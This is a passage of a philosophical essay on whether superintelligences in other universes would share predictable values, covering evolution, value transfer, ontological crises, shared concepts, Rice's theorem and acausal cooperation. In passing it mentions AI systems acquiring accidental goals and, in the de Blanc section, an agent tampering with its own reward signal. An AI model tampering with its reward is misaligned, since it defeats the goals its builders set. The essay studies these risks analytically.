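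Little of this carries over to a physically alien universe. Chemistry, planets and companies may have no counterparts there, and weapons may be harmless or impossible to survive. Founders could still be an unrepresentative group, but an observer couldn't infer from that how they differ from everyone else.

### Why superintelligences might not expand

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026), by contrast, predicts cooperative superintelligences that don't want to take over whole galaxies. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens if civilisations are common. At a tenth of the speed of light, probes starting near the centre of the Milky Way could settle all of it in about 500,000 years, a short time compared with the age of the galaxy. Vallstrom suggests that this hasn't happened because no civilisation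 has a good enough reason to do it.

Vallstrom's argument combines evolution with diminishing returns. Agents that share what they don't need do better than agents that keep it, so evolution often favours cooperation. Artificial minds that copy themselves with variations would face the same pressure. Extra resources matter less and less to an agent that already has plenty. He counts returns as diminishing only if they eventually grow more slowly than every root function (the square root, the cube root and so on), as logarithms do. For example, if an agent gains one unit of benefit each time its resources grow tenfold, it gains as much by going from one star to ten as by going from ten billion stars to a hundred billion.

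He also argues that breeding as fast as possible brings little advantage because every colony takes up space. Along a line, on average only one of each settler's offspring can carry the spread further, however many it produces, except for the first settler if the group can spread in both directions. On a surface, the settled area can grow no faster than the square of time. These limits come from geometry, so they should hold in any universe where colonies occupy space and travel takes time.

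The claim about diminishing returns depends much more on what the agent wants. Vallstrom's evidence is that human well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, and that people in many countries have become less violent and more tolerant as wealth has grown. But a mind that wants as many paperclips as possible values the billionth star as much as the first. A single civilisation with a goal like that would be enough to settle a galaxy, so Vallstrom's argument requires nearly all civilisations to lack such goals. He accepts that the silence suggests a common pattern, and attributes that pattern to pressures all civilisations share. An absence of other civilisations nearby would explain the silence equally well.

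Even if Vallstrom is right that superintelligences cooperate, the claim that they stay at home could be wrong, because cooperating civilisations can also expand. Hanson suggests that a very intense race could select for extreme cooperation within a group of related colonies, which would avoid competing with each other for the same oases and keep outsiders away.

### Whether superintelligences keep their makers' values

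The third premise of the Grabby Values Selection Thesis requires values to last, and they may be hardest to preserve when they pass from a species to the machines it builds. Three outcomes have quite different implications for the observer.

If makers faithfully transfer their values to superintelligences, those values will share any regularities that natural selection produces in the values of evolved species. But the makers may be a few powerful individuals rather than their whole species.

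If makers fail to transfer their values, their machines have accidental goals. These goals need not be evenly distributed across all possible goals, because a given method of building machines might tend to fail in particular ways or produce goals close to the makers' own. Suppose 60 per cent of makers value fairness for its own sake, and 30 per cent of makers transfer their values faithfully, whether or not they value fairness. If only 1 per cent of accidental goals include fairness, then 18.7 per cent of superintelligences value it. Nearly all of these got it by faithful transfer, so the accuracy of a prediction based on evolution would depend on how reliably makers can transfer their values.

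There is little evidence from real machines. In the same 2026 paper, Vallstrom reports that large language models generally behave cooperatively, and attributes this to the human writing they learn from. But in one set of tests the paper cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated only weakly, and GPT-4o did not cooperate. All three companies presumably wanted a helpful assistant, so similar intentions may have produced different dispositions. These are older models, and the tests measured behaviour, not final goals. The models also come from one planet and one way of building minds, so they provide very little evidence about how often makers elsewhere succeed in creating the values they intend.

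The remaining possibility is that a civilisation fixes its goals once, faithfully or by accident, and selection no longer changes them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how artificial minds could make this possible, since they need not age or die, can restore an earlier version of themselves if their goals drift, and can correct errors in stored data. Suppose a mind keeps several copies of each bit of its goal and goes by the majority whenever it makes new copies. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error in each round, a single copy will almost certainly pick up an error within a thousand rounds. With three copies, the majority has about a 74 per cent chance of being right every time, and with five it has about a 99 per cent chance.

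If superintelligences' goals became fixed, selection would end within each civilisation but continue between civilisations. Superintelligences would keep whatever values their founders had given them, deliberately or by mistake, by the time change stopped. If goals became fixed early, competition would have had little time to remove scruples about expansion, and the distribution of values across civilisations could stay very broad.

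Fixing goals early also requires a civilisation to control competition. Assadi uses the rise of farming to show what can happen otherwise. Early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more disease, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought. Most people would probably not have chosen this outcome. He argues that a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle prevent such outcomes. If each had a 50% chance of being absent, given that the earlier ones were absent, there would be a one in eight chance of having none of them. He adds, crediting Lukas Finnveden, that the problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

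### What a frontier requires

The model of competing colonists makes several assumptions about physics, and Hanson lists most of them. He gives at least a 5 per cent chance that the full set of assumptions will hold for at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

The speed of light stops a central government from controlling distant colonies. If orders and punishments arrived instantly, it could hold every colony to the same values, and selection among colonies would stop. Territory also has to be scarce, with useful resources concentrated in places that agents can occupy. Defence must be easier than conquest, or the first settlers won't keep what they claim. Where attackers usually win, selection favours fighting ability over speed. The patient strategy also becomes much riskier there, because any civilisation that turns its resources from weapons to good lives invites an attack.

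A small handicap also matters more in a longer race. In our universe, the expansion of space puts distant galaxies out of reach, so a probe that is a trillionth slower never falls far behind. If the race continued for a trillion trillion light-years, the same probe would end up a trillion light-years behind, and its rivals would have enclosed it. The Life world's grid is endless, so even the smallest handicap could eventually be decisive there, unless both sides can travel at the same top speed.

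In the indestructible world, the first settlers keep their territory forever. But they can't take apart their launchers and factories to make room for what they ultimately want, so a civilisation that expands before pursuing its final goal has to leave space for that goal and stop others from filling that space.

The thesis is much weaker in the abundance world, where a civilisation that never leaves home can have as much as one that settles everything. Civilisations lose nothing there by being cautious, and none displaces another. Minds with unlimited appetites would still hold most of the resources, but because they chose to take more, not because they outcompeted the others.

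In the no-barrier world, every place is within immediate reach, so there is no frontier and settling somewhere first gives no protection. A civilisation that planned to spread now and pursue its goal later might be rewritten by a rival first. The advantage could go to the first mind to change all the others, whatever it wanted. If the laws let it succeed, a single set of values could spread through the universe, and the observer could predict them only if she knew which mind had acted first.

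## Whether one universe's values can be understood in another

Even if the observer learned which mind had acted first and had a complete statement of its goal, she might not understand it, because the goal may be about something that doesn't exist under her laws of nature. The same problem arises in the other direction, since a sailor's wish to see the ocean again has no obvious meaning in a universe without water.

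### Stuff, patterns and mathematics

Some goals are about a particular kind of matter. A collector who wants gold wants atoms with 79 protons, so his goal can't be satisfied in a universe without protons. Oesterheld invented an extreme case, the Namuhs, who have art, trade, humour and philosophy much as we do. Their bodies need slightly different laws of physics, so no Namuh could exist in our part of the multiverse. They care only about other Namuhs, and they don't count simulated ones. We can state their goal in a sentence, but nothing that happens here could advance or hinder it.

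If the Namuhs did count simulated Namuhs, a computer here could contain something they cared about. Their goal would then be about a pattern that could exist under many kinds of physics. The desire for company is another example, because it needs only two minds that can affect each other. Such goals make sense in many universes, but the local laws can make them trivial or hopeless. Someone who wants beautiful things to last needs to do nothing to preserve them in the indestructible world, so a visitor might never notice the desire. In the no-barrier world, someone who wants privacy probably can't have it.

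Goals about mathematics or computation seem the easiest to understand from another universe. Oesterheld imagines civilisations of mathematicians who want to maximise mathematical knowledge. They would value a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and care very little about the three-billionth digit of pi. Both facts are the same in every universe, but how much each one matters depends on the mathematicians, so an outsider could follow all their proofs and still not know which ones they valued most.

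It isn't always clear which sort of goal an agent has. One paperclip maximiser might want bent steel wire, while another wants anything that holds sheets of paper together. In a universe with plenty of steel and paper, neither agent may ever need to find out which sort of goal it has.

### When an agent's model of the world changes

An agent that learns more physics may have to find out whether its old values can be understood in its new theory. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that plans with a model, or ontology, of what exists and how it behaves. When a new model leaves the agent's goal without a definite meaning, as in Taylor's argument about changing theories, de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent taught classical physics that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers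 defined by the movement of atoms. In the agent's new quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all.

De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one, with probabilities where the match is uncertain. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. To choose a translation, he compares the two models' predictions about where each action leads and what the agent will see. The best translation makes these predictions agree as closely as possible in both directions.

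De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The corridor actually has five places. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, and the places next to the ends with their old counterparts. It matched the new middle place with each of the two old inner places with a probability of about one half. The right-hand end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other place has 0, as one would hope. If the agent had wanted to stand second from the left, the same translation would have given that place a utility of 1 and the new middle place about 0.5.

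The method works here because both models describe the same corridor, and the agent keeps the same sensors and moves. An observer translating a goal from another universe has none of these advantages. Suppose that universe has a ring of five places, where an agent always sees "neither end". In the old model, an agent at one of the places is certain to see the right-hand end, which never happens in the new model. De Blanc's formula gives such a contradiction an infinite penalty, so every translation scores equally badly and the formula can't rank them. He calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models.

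An agent could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own sensory input, which it can recognise whatever theory it holds. AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, seeks a high reward signal in this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory for people who build agents, because they care about the outside world and an agent may tamper with the signal. Such a goal is also of limited help for prediction, because we could know that an alien wants a certain input and still know little about what it will do to its universe to get it.

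### Minsky's case for shared ideas

Translation would be easier if minds everywhere used some of the same concepts. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that we could talk to aliens who were willing to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. He called his arguments for this "very weak".

Minsky's first reason was that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it needs ways to represent objects, causes and goals. He noted that a scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features. A mind that remembered only whole scenes would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. Dividing scenes into objects lets a mind recognise parts it has seen before.

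Minsky's second reason was his sparseness principle, that similar things produced by relatively simple processes tend to be identical. He and his student Daniel Bobrow surveyed the first few thousand Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers, in order of the size of their rule sets. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one. Minsky saw this as a seed of arithmetic. He expected any machine that counted in a similar but different way to be so much more complicated that a brain would find ordinary counting first.

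He also argued that arithmetic is too rigid to alter slightly. If 139 and 145 were the same number, then 6 would be zero and 4 plus 5 would be 3. He explained that a small set of rules has a vast number of consequences, and there are too few such sets to produce every variation on those consequences. For example, there are only about a million programs of 20 bits but about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, so programs that short can produce hardly any of the strings.

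This doesn't quite show that every neighbour of a simple idea is complicated. A program that counts normally but prints 5 in place of 4 is only slightly longer than one that counts correctly. The faulty program is useless for keeping track of things, and Minsky admitted that how similar two ideas are depends on what we want to use them for. If so, sparseness requires minds to have similar uses for their ideas. Counting is useful where objects stay separate. If everything in a universe merged like raindrops, its minds might discover arithmetic late, although arithmetic would be just as true there.

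The choice of machine may matter too. In experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-copying programs arose readily in one language and never in another, so a survey in a different format might first find something other than counting.

The argument from economy depends on more assumptions about physics. In the abundance world, a mind doesn't need to use storage or computing sparingly. It would still have to recognise parts of scenes to learn, so that part of Minsky's case still holds. He also thought that solving a hard problem means finding parts of the situation that mostly contain an action's effects. The no-barrier world may have no such parts.

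Minsky also thought his arguments might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. A superintelligence may be long past those stages. And he expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways, so prime numbers are a better candidate for a shared concept than friendship is.

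### Why even physics might not be shared

The Wolfram Institute's *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), an essay by the physicist Stephen Wolfram, is much less hopeful. Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence is that almost all processes whose behaviour isn't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. On this view, the weather's computations are as sophisticated as a brain's, but we can't connect them with anything we would call a purpose. He concludes that alien intelligence is all around us and that the difficulty is relating to it.

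Minsky had also considered storms and stones. He replied that it makes no sense to call them intelligent if nobody can say how their "intelligence" resembles ours. The observer can agree with him, since a superintelligence is by definition good at reaching goals and a storm isn't. Wolfram's more relevant claim is that concepts can be translated only between minds that are not too different. He suggests that the human idea of excitement might translate to dogs but perhaps not to the weather.

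Wolfram extends this to physics. He argues that the laws we know follow from our limited computing power and our belief that we persist through time. An observer without these features might experience the same underlying reality under quite different laws. The theory is speculative, but if it is right, a mind with unlimited computing power might not find the same objects in its world as a human visitor would.

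Human values might be hard to explain even to aliens in our own universe. Whiteson (2026), a particle physicist, asks in *Do aliens do physics?* whether such aliens would arrive at our theories. Whiteson notes that even predicting a comet's path involves choosing what to leave out, such as the ice it loses or the way it tumbles. Aliens might make other choices. In one of Whiteson's stories, visitors land near Paris and refuse to share their technology "because of what will happen 74 years from today". They experience time as a complete structure, not as a flow. A human goal such as finding a cure soon, before more people die, might be hard to explain to them.

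Whiteson doesn't claim to know that aliens would do physics differently. In the Gizmodo interview *Aliens might not do physics like we do and that's a problem*, he allows that simple large-scale behaviour may be part of the universe and not just our way of seeing it. If so, aliens would study planets and particles as we do. But this would give minds common concepts only if they had the same planets and particles to study.

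Minsky and Wolfram disagree less than they seem to. Counting could be one of the few ideas that can be translated over a great distance. The observer might then understand an alien goal about numbers, and perhaps one about copying or exchange. But she would have no reason to think such goals are common, since nearly all humans can count and very few want to do it for its own sake.

### Whether a near miss is worth anything

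Even if two universes share enough concepts, the observer will probably get some details of a goal wrong. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that small omissions can be disastrous. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, so it repeats one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made great discoveries without making any. He thinks both futures would be nearly worthless by human standards.

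Yudkowsky doesn't expect other minds to develop the human wish for a steady trickle of novelty on their own, because he thinks it is a particular result of our evolution. Any agent that has to learn may need to try new things, but he thinks most possible agents would explore only as much as was useful and then stick with the best option they had found.

How fragile values are depends partly on how their components combine. Suppose a life has ten good features, each scored from 0 to 1. Losing one feature leaves 90 per cent of the life's worth if worth is the average of the scores, but nothing if it is their product. Yudkowsky's examples fit the product better. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fairly robust once someone has fully spelled them out, even if an agent pursues another goal alongside them, but that they are fragile in their initial definition, which is where the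 observer has difficulty.

Oesterheld agrees that human values are fragile, but thinks they are less fragile than Yudkowsky suggests. He says a world of repetitive happiness may be dull, but is far better than one full of suffering. He admits that his own focus on preventing suffering may influence this judgment. His task is also easier than programming an AI with one species' values, because he wants to benefit distant agents in general. If he misses one group's values but satisfies another's, he has still succeeded.

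Whether that happens depends on how agents' actual values are distributed. Oesterheld imagines two maps of the space of possible values. On the first, values form small clusters with empty space between them, so a guess that narrowly misses a cluster benefits nobody. On the second, values fill one compact region, so a slightly wrong guess near the middle still matches what somebody wants.

How value systems are arranged can matter more than how many there are. For example, if ten yes-or-no features describe each system, there are 1,024 possible systems, and agents might hold 512 of them. If those 512 are the systems with an even number of yeses, changing one feature of any of them produces values that nobody holds. If they are the systems with a yes for the first feature, changing any one of the other nine features produces values that somebody holds.

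Oesterheld offers a reason to expect few gaps, though he doesn't claim to know which map is right. The clusters on Earth partly reflect historical accidents, such as which rules ended up in which religion. Many people follow the Quran or the Bible, but few follow a mixture of the two. In a large enough multiverse, some other planet's version of the Bible requires fasting during Ramadan, and the mixture is no rarer than the originals.

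This works best for variations on similar creatures. Both maps assume that all value systems fit in the same space, and it's unclear where the Namuhs would go on a map whose directions stand for things found in our universe. The observer also has a stricter standard than Oesterheld. If she has to say what one particular superintelligence wants, a guess that only fits another with similar values is wrong.

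### Predicting a universe by running it

The observer might try to avoid interpreting alien concepts by simulating the other universe and watching what its minds do. Some schemes for trade between universes depend on such simulations. She would need enough computing power, and she would have to know the other universe's laws and starting conditions or else try a great many possibilities.

A weaker universe can't in general simulate a stronger one. A closed, deterministic machine with ten bits of memory has 1,024 possible states. Within 1,024 steps it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself, so it can't fully simulate a universe whose history runs longer without repeating. The same is true of a machine with 10^100 bits, though it can run much longer before it repeats. If a mind in the abundance world takes more reasoning steps before its first action than our universe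 will ever have time for, nobody here can predict that action by simulation. A mind there could simulate us if our laws are computable and it knew them.

Time is a problem even when there is enough memory. Wolfram notes that an ordinary computer can run any rule he picks and produce the same ultimate behaviour, but astronomically more slowly than if the rule were operating at the lowest level of a universe. He argues that many processes are computationally irreducible, which means that there is no shortcut to going through the steps.

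But Wolfram also holds that every irreducible process contains some regularities that allow shortcuts. In the Life world, for example, a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so anyone can work out that after four million undisturbed steps it will be a million cells further along. A goal can provide a similar shortcut. A beginner who can't foresee a chess program's moves can still predict that it will beat her, but only because she already knows that its goal is to win. The observer is still trying to discover the goal.

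### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even an observer with a program for every computable universe, and as much computing power as she liked, would have no general test for whether a program's universe would ever contain a mind that wants theorems. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s. The theorem covers every question about what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. No single procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

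The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. No program can answer this in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite. According to *Complexity and Intelligence*, a closed computable system can't solve the general halting problem either, so a universe with computable laws can't solve it.

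Suppose the observer had her test for theorem-lovers. She takes any program H and writes a new one that first runs H, throws away the result, and then generates a universe known to contain a theorem-lover. The new program produces the theorem-lover if H stops, and otherwise never reaches that step. She could therefore use her test to determine, for every H, whether it stops, which is impossible.

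The theorem doesn't rule out understanding a particular program, such as one that prints zeros forever and plainly contains no minds. It also doesn't apply to what happens within a fixed number of steps, since one can run the program that far and check.

It doesn't rule out statistics either. Minsky and Bobrow could work out what most of their small machines did without a method that works for every machine. The observer could draw 1,000 programs at random, run each for a billion steps and count what she finds. Suppose 20 contain only minds that want theorems, 60 contain only minds that want company, and the other 920 have produced no minds so far. She knows that at least 2 per cent of her sample contain a mind that wants theorems. Any of the other 980 might still produce one, so the true share could be as high as 100 per cent. Running the programs for longer can raise the lower figure, but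 there is no general rule for when to stop.

If she asks only about the first billion steps, ordinary sampling works well. With a sample of 10,000 programs, her estimate of the share with any given property will usually be within one percentage point of the truth, however many programs there are in total. She still has to choose a measure to sample from. She also has to recognise minds and their goals in the programs' output, and Wolfram reports that programs picked at random usually do things he can't relate to human purposes.

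Her sample would also be biased. A universe may need an enormous number of steps to produce superintelligences, first for evolution and then for their thinking. She would first find the minds that take the least computation to produce, and they may want different things from the most capable ones.

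## Cooperation between universes and shared norms

Some writers argue that agents with different final goals would act on a common compromise even if they were in places that can never affect each other. In this acausal cooperation, agents cooperate either by reasoning about each other's choices or because their choices are correlated. If superintelligences cooperate in this way, the observer could predict much of what they do from the compromise, without learning what any particular one wants.

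### The donation game

Oesterheld explains the idea with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players each receive the same letter and must either cooperate or defect, without communicating. Cooperating gives each of the other 19 players $2, and defecting gives the player herself $5. Each player cares only about her own money. Each gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

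A player gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do, so standard game theory recommends defecting. But the letter also says that the players think in similar ways about strange problems like this one. If all 20 were exact copies in identical surroundings, they would all give the same answer, and each would get $38 if they cooperated or $5 if they defected. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason "superrationality".

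The players don't have to be copies. Suppose each of the others cooperates with probability p if you cooperate and with probability q if you defect. On average, you get 38p dollars from cooperating and 38q + 5 from defecting, so cooperating is better if p exceeds q by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a million other players and the same payments, a difference of 0.00025 percentage points would be enough. In a big enough universe, even a slight correlation with each of many distant agents could matter.

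Decision theorists disagree about whether such correlations should count. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. It recommends defecting, because your answer has no effect on the other players' answers. Evidential decision theory also considers what your answer indicates about theirs. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) states that evidential decision theory, functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory recommend cooperating in cases like this.

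Defining a superintelligence as very good at reaching its goals leaves open whether it would cooperate with its copies. Copies that cooperate get $38 each and copies that defect get $5 each, which suggests that the cooperators reason better. A causal decision theorist can answer that each cooperator would have got $43 by being the only one to defect.

Oesterheld argues that in some problems of this kind, a causal reasoner would turn itself into a non-causal one. If it expects someone to copy it tomorrow and enter the copies in the donation game, changing itself today causes the copies to cooperate. But this gives it no reason to cooperate with agents that already exist in other universes, because nothing it does now can affect them.

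### Five conditions

Oesterheld lists five conditions for this kind of cooperation between distant civilisations:

1. The agents care at least partly about consequences, not only about following rules in their own conduct.
2. They care about what happens in parts of the multiverse other than their own.
3. Others can find out enough about their values.
4. Others are able to help them.
5. Helping them doesn't cost the helper as much as they gain.

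He thinks many people meet the first condition even if they reject consequentialism as a theory. In a survey of philosophers, 68 per cent said they would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed fewer people, and 8 per cent said they would not.

The fourth condition excludes the Namuhs, who care only about beings that can't exist here. It also largely excludes the civilisations of brilliant mathematicians, who would probably discover for themselves any theorem we could offer.

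To illustrate the fifth, Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples. Each has 100 tons of steel. When one of them uses steel for the other, the giver loses as much as the other gains, so neither benefits from cooperating. If production also becomes more efficient as output grows, they do best when the queen makes only paperclips and the king makes only staples.

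An agent doesn't have to receive help from the agents it helps. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If all three reason alike, A's decision to help B is evidence that C will help A.

The second condition may exclude most minds. An agent that wants only its own machine to calculate pi gains nothing from calculations elsewhere. Defenders can reply that a minority could be enough, as with the agents who might manipulate the universal prior, because the agents who do care about distant places can cooperate among themselves. But a prediction based on their cooperation would apply only to those agents, and the observer doesn't know whether the superintelligence in the opening case is one of them.

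Physics affects the last two conditions in particular. A mind in the abundance world gives up no matter or energy when it helps others, so it could be an ideal partner. A mind in the indestructible world could build things that distant agents want, but couldn't remove anything they hate.

### One utility function for everyone

Oesterheld proposes that all the cooperating agents maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions:

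u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is one agent's utility function and λᵢ is its weight. The form of the sum comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the compromise is itself a utility function, and it ranks one gamble at least as highly as another whenever every agent does, then it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and allows an agent to give all the weight to itself. Oesterheld argues for impartial weights because biased ones waste opportunities for mutual gain. Suppose each of two agents can either take 10 units of utility for itself or give 11 to the other. If both count their own utility double, each takes the 10, whereas if they weight both utilities equally, both give and each gets 11.

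Weighting agents' utility functions equally in a sum requires a common scale, because multiplying a function by 100 leaves the agent's preferences unchanged but makes it count 100 times as much. One solution is to rescale every function to run from 0 to 1. Oesterheld objects that this can heavily favour some agents. For example, one agent might care almost entirely about a state that is very rarely attainable, while another sorts all states into good and bad and can usually make a good one more likely. The rescaled sum would nearly always favour the second agent, so the first might have no reason to cooperate.

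Treutlein proves that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities to reach an outcome where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. He argues against setting the weights by rescaling the utilities, because some agents could end up worse off than without the compromise. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

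How much agents gain from cooperating depends on what they believe about each other. Suppose there are two kinds of agent with different goals, and the utility an agent produces for a goal is the square root of the share of its resources it devotes to that goal. Each kind thinks that a fraction p of agents elsewhere are of the other kind. If every agent devotes a share s to the other kind's goal and the rest to its own, each kind expects an average utility of (1 − p)√(1 − s) + p√s from each distant agent.

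| Fraction thought to be of the other kind | Best share to give | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 1/4 | 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 1/10 | 1.2 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

The gains from cooperation fall quickly as agents expect more of the others to share their goals, because they then expect fewer partners with different goals and expect each partner to give less. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease" and finds that the gains fall more slowly if utility grows with the logarithm of resources. Agents who expect nearly everyone to share their goals would therefore behave much as they would without cooperation.

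In Treutlein's model, correlated reasoning can also support many different compromises. He uses dependency equilibria, in which each agent's action is the best one given what it indicates about the others' actions. He proves that any outcome that improves on an ordinary equilibrium for some agents and harms none can be a dependency equilibrium. The agents therefore need some further reason to choose the same compromise. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could be a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to find it obvious, but it is much less clear that minds in other universes would find it obvious.

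The Nash solution needs as its starting point the outcome without an agreement, which the model does not specify. Treutlein also shows that a smaller group can sometimes do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating among themselves. In other cases, two agents who cooperate may leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

### Universes that specialise

Differences in physics can make cooperation more valuable. Suppose universe P can produce either 10 units of X or 2 units of Y, and its agent wants only Y. Universe Q can produce either 2 units of X or 10 units of Y, and its agent wants only X. Neither can send anything to the other, but each cares how much of the good it wants exists anywhere. If each agent produces what its universe is better at making, there will be 10 units of each good, rather than the 2 there would be if each produced the good it wants.

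P's agent still has to think that its own choice is good evidence about what Q's agent will choose. If it makes X, it expects 10 units of Y times the probability that Q's agent makes Y. If it makes Y, it gets 2 units at home plus 10 times the probability that Q's agent makes Y. Making X is therefore better only if Q's agent is more than 20 percentage points more likely to make Y when P's agent makes X than when it makes Y. If both agents instead maximise a weighted sum of X and Y, they specialise as long as neither good counts for more than five times as much as the other.

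An abundance of X in P would reflect what P's physics makes easy to produce and what someone elsewhere wants, so a visitor could be wrong to infer that P's agent valued X itself. Two minds acting on the same compromise can therefore fill their universes with quite different things while maximising the same sum. To predict what P's agent makes, an observer would need to know P's physics and the wishes of distant agents, but might not need to know the final goal of P's agent.

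In a more exotic example, the inhabitants of a universe that allows unlimited computing love diplomatic rituals and want other universes to contain embassies with ambassadors of their species. A mind in our universe could build an embassy with few resources, and they could run an enormous number of happy lives in return. Our universe may have too little computing power to simulate theirs, but they could give control of their computers to an agent designed so that outsiders can easily prove how it will behave.

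### Agreement by proof

Such proofs could replace simulation even between equals. If A simulates B, who is simulating A, each simulation contains another and the process may never end. A short result in logic called Payor's lemma avoids this. Let x be the statement that every member of some group cooperates. Suppose the members can prove that they follow this rule: if there is a proof that "if x is provable, then x is true", they all cooperate. The lemma then shows that they do cooperate:

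1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, then x is true" is also true.
2. So if x is provable, that conditional is provable too.
3. By the rule, x is then true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together prove the conditional.
5. The condition in the rule is therefore met.
6. So x is true, and everyone cooperates.

The logic is the same in every universe, but whether a mind follows the rule depends on how that mind works. Each member has to learn that the others follow the rule.

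A view called acausal normalcy uses this kind of reasoning to support shared norms. On this view, civilisations would do better to work out which norms reflective minds everywhere could broadly accept than to bargain with one stranger at a time. Moral philosophers already work on a similar question. The most likely norms concern respect for boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a computer firewall. For example, a civilisation should get the consent of others before visiting them or filling their region with copies of itself.

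In this theory, a boundary is an approximate separation between causes on one side and effects on the other. The no-barrier world has no such physical boundaries, though its inhabitants might still agree to leave certain regions alone. In the indestructible world, nobody can damage what lies inside a boundary, so the norm would mostly protect empty space that others might fill.

Acausal normalcy doesn't imply that every mind will follow such norms. Humans often violate boundaries, and defenders of the view strongly doubt that AI systems would automatically discover and obey the norms. The observer could therefore correctly predict which norms reflective minds would accept and still be wrong about what a particular superintelligence does.

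### The cosmic host

In a 2024 draft, Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", an entity or group whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence. Its members might be superintelligences, civilisations the size of galaxies, beings who run simulations of worlds like ours, or gods, and some might live under other physical laws.

Bostrom suggests several ways these members could come to support the same norms. They might share preferences because enlightened minds discover the same moral truths, or because advanced societies with AI advisers tend towards the same values. They might even share preferences because most failed attempts to give an AI the intended goals produce the same accidental goal. Members who want different things might instead negotiate, or predict each other's choices and adjust their own.

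Such predictions could give the host influence over places it can't reach. Suppose member A wants a distant civilisation to keep its promises, because member B will predict whether the civilisation keeps them and treat A better if it does. If the civilisation cares about what A does elsewhere, it has a reason to keep its promises even though A can't punish it.

Bostrom thinks humanity would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect the host's norms. He compares us to a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment who leaves the window open because the others want it open, even though she is strong enough to close it. He expects superintelligences to follow the norms when they have prudential reasons to. If the only reasons are moral, whether they follow the norms may depend on whether they have moral motives.

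The observer learns little from this about what the norms require, and Bostrom allows that the host could be uncoordinated or in conflict. He also leaves open how much say each member has, and mentions possible rules such as one vote per civilisation, per joule of free energy, or per computing operation. These rules raise the same problems as choosing a measure, including that no unit makes sense in every universe.

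Bostrom's most useful suggestion for prediction is that the host may care less about what a new superintelligence wants than about how cooperative it is. Its cooperativeness may depend on how easily it can satisfy its goals. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of 100 galaxies. Minds like that are easier to accommodate than minds that always want more.

### Letting strangers choose

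Ten years earlier, in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) had proposed what he called a second-best solution. If people couldn't work out how to give a superintelligence good values, they might make it follow the preferences of AIs elsewhere in the multiverse and hope that some of those AIs had values close to ours.

In the original version, the AI would copy the physical structures it believed alien AIs would build, so it would need to know which similarities matter. We consider a large person more similar to a small person than to a cylinder of the large person's size and weight, but a crude physical measure might give the opposite result. In another version, the AI would do what it believed alien AIs would tell it to do if someone asked them.

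A third version uses trade. The makers give their AI a "porous" value, which covers a huge region but leaves most of it free for other uses. For example, the AI might want alien AIs to make a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte data file. The aliens can easily make this file, and in return our AI lets them influence what it does here, perhaps for humanity's benefit. A data file suits trade between universes because it can take many physical forms. The aliens have to guess which file the AI wants, but a superintelligence could try a vast number of guesses.

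Bostrom combines an AI's main goal U₁ with the porous value U₂ as follows, leaving out a tiny extra term:

U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

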